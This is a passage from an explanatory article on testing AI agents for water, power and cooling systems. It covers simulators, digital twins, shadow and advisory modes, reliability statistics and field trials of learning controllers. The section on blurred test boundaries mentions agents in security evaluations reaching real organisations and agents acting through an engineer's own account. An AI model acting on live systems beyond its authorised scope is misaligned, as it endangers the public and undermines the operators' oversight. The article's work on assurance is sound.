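# AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure: Where Testing Ends and Real-World Impact Begins

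## AI agents in infrastructure and the difference between test and live systems

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply a society's essential services, such as electricity, drinking water, transport, communications, health care and banking. *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), defines it by the damage a disruption would do to public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. The US government counts sixteen such sectors, including dams and food, and private companies own and run many of the systems.

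Operators in these sectors have begun to try out AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. The model may be a large language model, like those behind chatbots, or a much narrower one trained to run a single process. Either way, the agent's mistakes can have effects outside the computer, so operators want to try it first in a test environment, a system built for trials, where failures should harm nobody outside it. The live system, which engineers also call production, delivers the real service. A bank can make its test website a near copy of the live one, but a waterworks can't copy its live system that closely, so its engineers work through a series of stages that are each partly real.

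### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides into three parts. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. When the equipment is spread across a city, operators supervise it through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings at a control centre and sends commands to the remote sites.

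Engineers commonly sort all this with the Purdue model, a scheme of levels from the equipment in the field up to the company's offices. Santander Pelaez (2023), in *Controlling network access to ICS systems*, sets out a widely used version, with a buffer network between levels 3 and 4 that separates OT from ordinary office computing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries in all adopted that version for their joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and gave examples of AI use at each level. Applied to a water utility, it looks roughly like this:

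| Purdue level | In a water utility | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank-level sensors, pump motors, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The programmable controller at a pump station | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and operator screens for one plant | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment faults |
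| 3: site-wide supervisory | Archive of readings, engineering workstations | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Planning, billing, email | Language models and agents for office workflows, analysis of OT data |

Predictive models, then, are mostly at levels 0 to 3, and language models are mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the utility has exported from the OT network. The examples include both established and potential uses, so they don't show how common each use is. Still, the pattern is consistent with an earlier workshop report from Georgetown University, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which found no explicit example of generative AI in OT among the uses that US agencies and the research literature had reported by then. The report added that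 its sources often didn't make clear what kind of AI an operator was using.

Newer designs would bring language models closer to the equipment. In *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*, Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues (2026) propose an agent for water networks in Jordan whose language model could close valves, change pump speeds and isolate whole zones. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue against giving a language model direct control of the equipment because it may issue commands that are physically impossible or break a limit, tends to settle on mediocre solutions to optimisation problems, and may respond too slowly. In their design, the language model only sets targets, such as expected demand, and a separately trained optimiser runs the pumps and valves. This is closer to how CISA and its partners found language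 models being used.

### One pump schedule from simulator to live control

A water utility might want an agent to decide when its pumps run. The agent has to keep tank levels between a minimum and a maximum while holding down the electricity bill. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) explains that it must also avoid switching the pumps too often, which wears them, and let the water in the tanks turn over so that it stays fresh. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained such an agent for a real utility with six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

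The agent starts in a simulator, a program that calculates how the network would respond, so that its errors do no harm. Patel and colleagues built theirs from the utility's records for 2019 to 2023, but the pumps and the consequences were simulated. Across 330 sample cases from those records, the agent that balanced tank levels against cost produced 87% fewer violations of the tank limits than historical operation, and saved 0.2% on cost. The reduction in violations was achieved in a simulator, and Patel and colleagues warn that a simulator's errors can lead an agent to learn misleading patterns.

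A simulator also leaves out whatever its builders did not think to include. The reward in this case counted tank levels and energy cost but not wear, and the agent could change its settings every fifteen minutes, or 96 times a day. The simulated pumps never broke down from this switching, so the engineers had to know that real ones might. When the researchers capped the changes at twelve, the reduction in violations shrank from 80% to 60% on forty further cases.

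Wen and colleagues tested their system in EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's simulator for water networks. Their best version used far less energy than the alternatives but had a 15% violation rate for the minimum pressure limit. These violations were simulated, but in a real town they would mean weak water supply at some taps.

The next stage uses a digital twin, a computer model of a particular real system that its operators keep up to date with that system's data. A water network's twin starts with the real pipe layout, that morning's tank levels and that day's demand, but everything that happens after the agent's first command is simulated. Any gaps in the measurements also carry over into the twin. Jordan loses about half the water it produces to leaks, theft and metering problems, so a twin based only on customers' bills would miss much of the water flowing through the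 network.

People use the term "digital twin" loosely. Fasha and colleagues include one in their design, but the model in their demonstration had no live feed from a SCADA system, so it was a simulator under the definition above. The model had 1,164 junctions and represented a typical district of Amman. When they simulated a burst pipe, their software flagged fifteen pipes with unusual flow around the leak, and a language model turned the findings into an emergency report.

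Next, the engineers can run a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real controllers to a simulated physical process. Here, they connect a real pump-station controller to the simulated network and let the agent send it commands. The controller's software, alarms and delays are real, but the motor and the water are simulated. The test can expose commands that arrive too late or that the controller rejects, but it cannot reproduce the condition of equipment in the field, such as an underground valve that has been sticking for ten years.

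In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data, and the utility records its decisions without carrying them out. The demand, prices, equipment and sensor faults are all real, and so are the consequences, but these follow from the operators' decisions, not the agent's. Suppose the agent would have started a pump at two in the morning and the operators did not. By six the tank is lower than the agent's schedule would have left it, so the agent's next decision responds to a situation it would not have caused. Shadow mode is therefore good evidence of how an agent handles real data from hour to hour, but weak evidence of where a whole day of its decisions would lead.

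Advisory mode closes part of that gap. The agent recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. When the operator agrees, a real pump starts, which affects households. If the utility runs this for a fixed period to evaluate it, it is doing real-world testing, which is a time-limited trial of a system outside the laboratory, on real people or services. How much the operator protects households depends on the circumstances. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical power-grid operator, short of time and weary of alarms, who accepts an unsafe recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The results are also hard to interpret because they reflect both the agent's recommendations and the operators' decisions. If the operators reject one recommendation in ten, the trial doesn't show what would have happened had they accepted it.

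In closed-loop control, the agent's decisions go to the equipment without a person approving each one. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any system whose output feeds back into its control.) The data, equipment and consequences are now all real, and all follow from the agent's choices. The utility has two main protections left. Operating limits are fixed bounds, enforced outside the agent, that its actions cannot exceed. For example, the station's own controller might block any command from the agent that would let a tank fall below a set level. Fallback is the return to conventional automation or manual control when the agent fails or somebody switches it off, and it works only while there are people who still know how to run the pumps by hand.

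Patel and colleagues suggest introducing the agent more gradually, through a hybrid that starts from a schedule the utility used in similar past conditions. If the simulator predicts that this schedule would break a limit, the agent's settings replace it for part of the next 24 hours.

None of these water projects has reported results from a live network. Fasha and colleagues plan three phases: alerts, recommendations that need approval, and autonomous control. They have shown only the first, on simulated data. They would require the utility's clearance to connect to SCADA, a cybersecurity check, safety validation and regulatory approval before an agent acts by itself on a live network. Another obstacle is that many Jordanian networks have mostly hand-operated valves, which software cannot control.

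In engineering, assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good record in advisory mode supports advisory use, but the utility needs further assurance before it lets the system act without an operator.

### Four ways the line blurs

In theory, the pump agent moves from test to live at a known moment, when somebody decides to act on its output. Teams on real projects can lose track of that moment in at least four ways.

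A test environment may have an open path to live systems. A test bench with a real controller might share a network with the pump stations, or a digital twin's data feed might carry commands as well as readings. An agent with general internet access during a test can also reach live equipment outside the utility running the test. In 2023, Santander Pelaez searched the internet and found 499 operator screens for industrial processes that anyone could open, almost half of them through remote-access software with no login, and more than 25,000 industrial control devices that could be reached online.

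An agent under test may also mistake real systems for simulated ones. The pump agent sees a station only as a list of readings and a set of available commands, and a good digital twin provides the same ones. The more realistic engineers make the test, the fewer differences there are in the data that could distinguish the two. If the agent's instructions describe everything it encounters as a simulation, it has little reason to be cautious when it reaches a real system. In 2026, several security evaluations of AI agents did reach real organisations.

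Evaluation and updates usually continue after an agent enters service. CISA and its partners describe moving a system into production "for additional testing" after enough trials elsewhere. A model that fitted the network last year becomes less accurate when a new housing estate changes the pattern of demand, a problem that engineers call drift. Engineers retrain the model to correct this, but the tests covered only the old version. An outside company that hosts a language model can also change it. Wen and colleagues tried several commercial models, one of them a preview release. Fasha and colleagues ran a small open model on their own computer, mainly for cost and privacy. This also keeps the model the same until they replace it.

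Finally, an agent may use a person's access, with no separate test stage. For example, an engineer at the utility might ask a general-purpose assistant to sort out next week's pump schedule and let it work through her own account. The agent can then change whatever she can. Nobody built a test version, because nobody thought of this as installing a new control system. Thapa and colleagues use the name shadow AI for AI that staff use without approval or documentation, and mention troubleshooting and operational decisions among its likely uses in infrastructure. (This is unrelated to shadow mode, in which the utility knows what is running.) Using a personal login also makes it harder to tell afterwards who did what, since the agent's actions are logged under the engineer's name.

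### Why infrastructure is harder to test than ordinary software

A software company that releases a bad update can usually restore the previous version within hours. The utility using the pump agent can restore the old schedule just as fast, but it would still have to repair any pipe that burst in the meantime. In Amman, where water is supplied on a rota, the repeated filling and emptying already damages the pipes, and an agent that switched pumps carelessly could add to the strain. Even a restart can be unacceptable. NIST notes that operators of OT must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, which leaves little room for trial and error.

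The systems also depend on one another. NIST describes a failure that starts in the radio links of a power company's SCADA system. The control centre can no longer monitor the grid, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting blackout stops water treatment and wastewater collection. Water systems can also affect the grid, since they account for some 30 to 40% of the electricity that US municipalities use, according to a government estimate that Wen and colleagues cite. If many utilities bought the same pump agent and it chose the same low-tariff hour for each of them, their pumps would start together. A test at any one utility would show a modest saving and no problems. Thapa and colleagues make the general point that shared models can spread a failure between systems with no physical connection.

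Size also makes a full physical copy impractical. The Amman model covers a single district and has 1,310 pipe segments, and no utility will bury a second set for testing. Much of the existing equipment would also be hard to duplicate, since OT often stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes beyond 20, past the point where the manufacturer supports it. NIST recommends trying security patches on a test system before installing them, "if possible", and advises operators to introduce software changes in increments across a system. For the pump agent, that could mean starting with one station while the other five stay on the old schedule.

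## How much a trial can show before an agent goes live

Suppose the water utility gives the agent closed-loop control of one pump station for 35 days, about as long as a trial of a learning controller at a chemical plant. No tank runs dry, no main bursts, and nothing else dangerous happens. The operators want to know how often to expect a dangerous failure if they leave the agent in charge. They can estimate this, but the estimate is much less reassuring than five weeks without a dangerous failure might suggest.

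### What a clean record is worth

It makes sense to give software a failure rate, even though a program doesn't wear out as a pump does. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explained why in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program's faults are there from the start, but its inputs from the outside world arrive more or less at random, so its failures also come at random.

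If failures come at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

The pump trial ran for 840 hours without a failure, so the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/840, or one failure per 280 hours. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. An agent with a rate of one failure per 280 hours would fail about 31 times a year, but one in twenty such agents would get through the 35-day trial without a failure. The bound is the highest rate that is still plausible after the trial, and the real rate may be far lower. If the agent had failed once during the trial, the bound would have risen to about one failure per 177 hours.

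By the same formula, the utility needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one plant, to show that an agent has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even a good agent might not pass. To have a 90% chance of running that long without a dangerous failure, it would need a true rate of about one per 28 million hours, far better than the target.

### Safety integrity levels

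One dangerous failure per million hours is an ordinary target in industrial safety. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that detect a hazardous situation and act on it, for example by closing a valve. Engineers assign each function these systems perform one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), based on the risk at hand and the risk they are willing to accept, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. For functions that work continuously, each level is a band of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics, and the hours needed to reach the least demanding edge of each band come from *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015).

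| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | about 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | about 34,000 years |

The 35-day trial falls short of even SIL 1 by a factor of about 360.

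The pump agent may not need a SIL, though. Safety functions are normally added to ordinary process control and act when that control can't cope. Lundteigen notes that a control function comes under functional safety when safety depends on it continuously, as in railway signalling. Whether the table applies to an agent therefore depends on what else protects the public from its mistakes.

Ladkin adds that IEC 61508 sets these figures for whole safety functions, including hardware, and sets none for software alone. The standard treats software failures as design faults and mostly prescribes ways of developing the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

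### The 1993 argument that testing is not enough

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same result using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial belief about the failure rate as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion, the chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A failure-free record of any length therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After the pump agent's 840 hours, the chance of a further year without failure is 840/9,600, or about 9%.

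Littlewood and Strigini were considering requirements like the one for civil aircraft, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By their formula, testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before they could give a system a 50% chance of running another billion without one.

Repairing faults as they appear in testing brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

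Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would still need 114 years. They also examined the popular proposal to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Three versions that each fail once in a million runs would outvote almost every error if they failed independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to using a second AI model to check the first one's commands, especially if both were trained on similar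 data.

Neither paper denies that very reliable software can exist, but its builders couldn't know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. Civil aviation kept its numerical reliability requirement but certified software on the quality of the development work. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of showing that the software met the requirement.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reaffirms the basic message of the earlier paper but rejects the fixed numerical ceilings that others had read into it. How much an operator can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. One option is to accept a less strict requirement early in a system's service life, which makes the decision openly one about acceptable risk. A utility that starts its agent on one station out of six is doing something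 similar, though it may not have told its customers so.

### Four ways to need fewer hours

Plants that run the same agent can pool their operating hours, so 342 plants collect about 3 million hours in a year. The general formula in a set of NASA workshop slides (2023) allows this, since it counts n units running for t hours as nt hours. American telephone switches built up their reliability record in this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite reports that the switches met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

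But pooling hours from many plants works only if the plants are alike. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require the distribution of future inputs to be identical, not just similar, to that of the inputs in the record. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A site whose inputs match the record except for that combination will see failures that the record never contained. Waterworks differ from one another far more than that. Pooling also assumes that every site reports every failure, and it puts the agent in charge of hundreds of real plants before anyone has shown that it is fit to run one. If the agent's true rate were exactly one dangerous failure per million hours, the year's test would produce three on average.

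The utility could also count what it knew before the trial, such as the vendor's record with earlier agents. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but find that it adds little. If all nine earlier products met the requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, there is still about a 9% chance (1 in 11) that the tenth won't. This calculation assumes that somebody could verify the other nine and that the tenth is the same kind of product, although engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A strong enough prior belief would justify confidence in the agent, but then the trial would hardly matter. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if they more or less believed that before the test.

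A simulator can run faster than real time, which helps most with slow systems. The pump agent makes a decision every fifteen minutes, so 3 million hours contain 12 million decisions. At a tenth of a second each, the speed Butler and Finelli used in their example, a computer could simulate them all in two weeks. They conceded that very slow systems could be tested to high reliability this way, but warned that checking each answer may take longer than producing it.

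Engineers can also concentrate their tests on dangerous moments. If a severe storm hits the network once a year and the agent handles 3,000 simulated storms without a failure, the bound is one failure per 1,000 storms, or one per 1,000 years from that cause. This is a strong result from a modest amount of computing, but it holds only if the simulated storms resemble real ones and the engineers know how often real ones come. It also covers only the hazards they thought to list. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the point that ample computing removes the shortage of test hours but moves the doubt to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. Extra hours in Patel and colleagues' simulator, for example, would not have revealed the pump wear that it left out.

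The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do, so that less depends on it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in simple, separate systems. They also mention British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection has to come from elsewhere. *Design for Validation* sets out the same principle for aircraft, that a system's reliability shouldn't depend directly on quantities engineers can't measure accurately.

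Testing a separate controller that blocks dangerous commands can take far less time than testing the agent alone. If the agent issues a dangerous command at most once per 280 hours, as the 35-day trial suggests, and the controller lets through fewer than one in 3,600 of these commands, they reach the pumps less than once per million hours. To support the one-in-3,600 figure, engineers could send the controller about 11,000 varied dangerous commands on a test bench and check that it blocks them all, which might take days instead of centuries. The statistical method also suits this kind of device because, as Ladkin notes, protective functions often return to a known starting state after each use, so one test doesn't affect the next.

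This approach seems the most promising of the four, because it relies on a claim about a simple device instead of one about a complicated model. It assumes that engineers can express the danger as a fixed limit. A limit on tank level won't stop an agent from issuing individually harmless commands that together wear out the pumps or let water go stale. The approach also assumes that the controller won't fail at the same time as the agent, but a level sensor stuck at "full" could mislead both.

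Giving an agent a narrower job helps for similar reasons. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to assign each cyber-defence agent a single stage of the work, so that it has fewer possible actions and is easier to train.

### What an update does to the count

All these hours apply to only one version of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. To trust the repaired program as much as its predecessor, the operator needs confidence that the repair added no new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to get that confidence except by running the program for a long time again. This worry predates learned controllers like the pump agent. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers began to replace hard-wired relays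 in the 1980s, safety engineers objected that software was too easy to change.

The problem is worse with a learned model because retraining can change how it responds to situations unrelated to the reason for the update. If the utility retrains its pump agent every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours, and the bound on any one version's failure rate never gets better than one failure per 243 hours. Ten years without a failure would not improve that bound unless the utility could show that the versions behave alike. Vendors' updates to models they host cause the same problem, and the utility may not know when to restart the count. A simple controller that enforces operating limits can stay the same through these updates, so the evidence about it can remain valid.

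### Why trial conditions differ from service

The 3/t formula also assumes that conditions during the trial resemble those after the agent goes live. A 35-day trial in summer, for example, would include no frozen pipes. An event that occurs once a year on average has about a 9% chance of falling within a trial of that length, and a once-a-decade event has about a 1% chance. Nobody would think to look for some differences. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A trial in a place with good GPS reception would have missed this dependence, however long it ran.

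Operators who know that a trial is under way are likely to watch the screens more closely, and may top up a low tank before it runs dry, so the log shows no failure. Such a log does not meet Ladkin's conditions, under which the statistics hold only if somebody detects and records every failure, including those masked by another event. A year later the same operators may have other work to do and less practice in running the pumps by hand. In a careful trial, testers would therefore record each intervention and estimate what would have happened without it, though that estimate would again come from a model.

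The agent also changes the conditions it operates in. The old records come from a schedule in which operators filled the tanks overnight. Once the agent fills them at other hours, it creates combinations of tank level and demand that rarely appear in those records, and it must base its next decisions on them. If it also switches the pumps more often than people did, wear builds up and the risk of a breakdown grows each month, so the failure rate will be lower in the first five weeks than later.

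### Readiness scores for agents

Lazer and colleagues argue that existing assurance methods mostly suit AI systems that run briefly and don't act on their own. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index for agents that do act on their own. Bousetouane works at the University of Chicago and at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index. The index scores an agent out of 100 in four areas: its behaviour under test, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with applicable rules, and the organisation's arrangements for monitoring it and rolling it back. The total is a geometric mean, so a very low score in one area lowers it sharply. Some defects, such as a critical safety failure, cap the total at 64, one point below the minimum for "ready with caveats".

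This is a sensible checklist, and the cap prevents good paperwork from hiding a dangerous fault. But there is little evidence that the score predicts anything. Bousetouane tested twelve set-ups in health care and finance, scored each on 25 exchanges, and then gave each an exam of ten exchanges with different traps. Eight failed and four passed. He reports an AUC of 0.98, which means that in nearly every pairing of a failed set-up with a passed one, the failed one had the lower score. But there were only 32 such pairings, and six of the eight failures had deliberately weak instructions and controls, which directly lower the score. Of the three set-ups rated "ready with caveats", two failed the exam.

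An agent that passes all ten exchanges in a test could still have a failure rate of about one exchange in four, at 95% confidence. Bousetouane also ran 10,000 exchanges, in which the mid-sized model with good instructions failed 9 times out of 1,667. He cautions that these rates come from deliberately hostile tests and don't predict failures in production. The same software set and graded both the scoring tests and the exams, so the results show that the index can predict the grades this software later gives. Bousetouane doesn't compare the scores with failures in service, and none of the twelve set-ups controlled any equipment.

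## Learning controllers tried on working plants: data-centre cooling and chemical production

In 2016 Google tested a learned model on the cooling of a working data centre. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, let a learned model operate two valves at a working chemical plant. Both companies moved from advice to closed-loop control in steps, and took most of those steps on live equipment. The water utility might do much the same with its pump agent.

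### Google's data centres, from advice to direct control

A data centre gets rid of its servers' heat with pumps, chillers and cooling towers. The settings of this equipment interact with one another and with the weather, so engineers can't write a good rule for every situation. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe how Google and its AI company DeepMind instead trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting wouldn't break an operating constraint.

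At this stage the system only made recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Evans and Gao tested it at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and report a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Their graph shows one "typical day", on which PUE drops sharply when the recommendations start and jumps back when they stop. The weather is unlikely to have changed at both of those moments, so the graph is good evidence that the recommendations had an effect, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be over a year.

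The 40% also applies to only part of a data centre's energy use. Evans and Gao report a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, that cut would lower PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the building's energy.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators prompted the move to direct control by telling DeepMind that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling at several data centres. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators had rejected a recommendation, or why, although this would have been the most useful thing to know before removing the need for their approval.

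Every five minutes, the 2018 system's cloud software took a snapshot of the sensor readings, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software dropped any combination that would break a safety constraint or in which it had low confidence. It sent the best remaining combination to the data centre, where the local control system checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out. This local check is an operating limit that still works if the model or the cloud software is wrong.

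Four of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list concern handing control back from the AI. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the system left it automatically after violating a constraint. To avoid sudden changes, control then passed smoothly to conventional rules. This fallback is more dependable than one that needs people to run pumps by hand, because people can lose that skill without practice.

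Google also limited the agent to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later, which they credit to the growing amount of training data. But they compare the system with past performance, not with conventional control over the same months, so weather or equipment changes could explain part of the improvement. The graph also plots a trailing twelve-month average, although the system had been in direct control for less than a year, so it is hard to tell what each point covers.

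After the move to direct control, people no longer approved each command. The experiment continued, though. Google kept adding training data and planned to widen the agent's limits as the technology matured. Wider limits would let the agent try settings on a live data centre that it had not been allowed to use before.

### Alternating days in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in far more detail, including trials at two sites with the building-management company Trane Technologies. One site was a university plant that chilled water for several campus buildings, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both already had a conventional controller, a set of rules for which equipment runs and at what set points.

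Every five minutes, the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It ruled out those likely to break a constraint and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time, or roughly 14 times for each day it was in control, it instead tried a promising action whose effect was less certain, so that it could learn from the result.

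*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as reinforcement learning but not Google's data-centre cooling, because a controller can save energy by prediction alone. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe the two algorithms as similar. Whether an agent counts as reinforcement learning matters less to the people in the building than whether it experiments on their equipment. Google's 2018 system was apparently more cautious about this, since it discarded low-confidence actions.

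To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the conventional controller for three months at each site. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. This design suits infrastructure because the plant serves as its own comparison, so researchers don't need a second, matching building. Neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller runs on every day of the week once a fortnight.

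Alternating between controllers can still give misleading results if one happens to get more of the easy hours. Suppose conventional control uses 100 units of energy in a cool hour and 200 in a hot one, while the agent uses 90 and 190. The agent saves 10% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones. If 60% of the agent's hours are cool, but only 40% of the conventional controller's are, the agent averages 130 units an hour and the conventional controller 160, so the agent appears to save 19%.

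Luo and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the hours into buckets by outdoor temperature and by building load, which is the amount of cooling the building needs. They compared the controllers only within the same bucket, then averaged the differences according to the time spent in each. In symbols, this is roughly

saving = Σ w_b × (C_b − A_b) / C_b

where w_b is the share of time in bucket b, and C_b and A_b are the average energy use per hour under the conventional controller and the agent. In the example, with equal time in cool and hot hours, the formula gives 7.5%. It corrects only for the conditions used to define the buckets. If a chiller happened to be faulty on more of one controller's days, the bias would remain.

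Carry-over is harder to remove. A controller that lets the building warm up towards the end of its day saves energy, but the next day's controller has to use more to cool it down again. Luo and colleagues therefore left out the first two hours after each handover. This avoids penalising the second controller unfairly, but the comparison still counts the first controller's savings while excluding the extra energy used to cool the building afterwards. Effects that last longer than two hours, such as heat stored in thick walls, would still affect the results. The distortion was probably small here, because the temperature constraints left the agent little room to delay cooling. On a plant where today's settings affect output for a week, alternating days would be useless, and engineers would need much longer periods and a much longer trial.

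Fallback can also bias the result. If the agent fails on a difficult afternoon and the conventional controller takes over, those hours drop out of the agent's record unless the analysts count them against it.

Each controller also ran for only about 45 days in three months. The comparison uses hours, but hours in the same day share weather and faults, so they are far from independent. Luo and colleagues report each saving as a single figure, so it is unclear how much of it could be chance. They do show that the agent saved more in cool weather and at low load. A controller has fewer options when the equipment is close to full capacity. One trial ran from July to November 2021, so a site with a long hot season might save less. But engineers had already tuned the conventional controllers, and Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

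### What went wrong on site

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent learned from less than a year of records and then from the live equipment. The records contained little information about the effect of different settings, because the conventional controller had made the same choices over and over. A model could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load without using the settings at all. Such a model would be useless for choosing settings, yet it would look excellent in shadow mode, where the conventional controller still makes all the choices.

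Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model's input, for example from two chillers to one, and checking whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers expected. They turned a few dozen of these expected relationships into a test score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also accepted worse overall prediction accuracy when a model did better on this test. Later they trained the agent only on data from days when it was controlling the cooling, even though they had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

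Writing down the constraints was slow because facility managers could recognise a bad situation, but nobody had ever asked them to list every rule in mathematical form. The team wrote 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on conditions in the plant, such as water temperature. Some of these conflicted, which sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. The conventional controller also sometimes did things that the constraints forbade the agent to do, and the team relaxed those constraints. That was reasonable, but it means that the agent's limits changed during the trial, partly because they were reducing its energy savings. Trane's building-management system separately checked the agent's commands and could modify them before they reached the equipment.

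The constraints on plant conditions also depended on sensors, some of which had drifted or were stuck on one value. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the main sensor, the highest temperature allowed. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction, but if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same setting would have supplied water that was too warm.

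The plant accepted the agent's commands only after an operator had flipped a switch. It went back to conventional control if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either Trane or the AI team could also stop the agent by hand, but only Trane could switch it on again after a manual stop.

It is less clear what the trial tested, because the system kept changing. The team retrained the agent every day and changed the software that passed its commands to the equipment several times. No version ran for more than a day or so, so the savings came from the whole procedure of daily retraining and repair. The savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues can't tell how much of that growth came from better models, software fixes or autumn weather. The *Survey* describes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Unlike most of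 the other trials, these had a clear end.

### Two valves at a chemical plant

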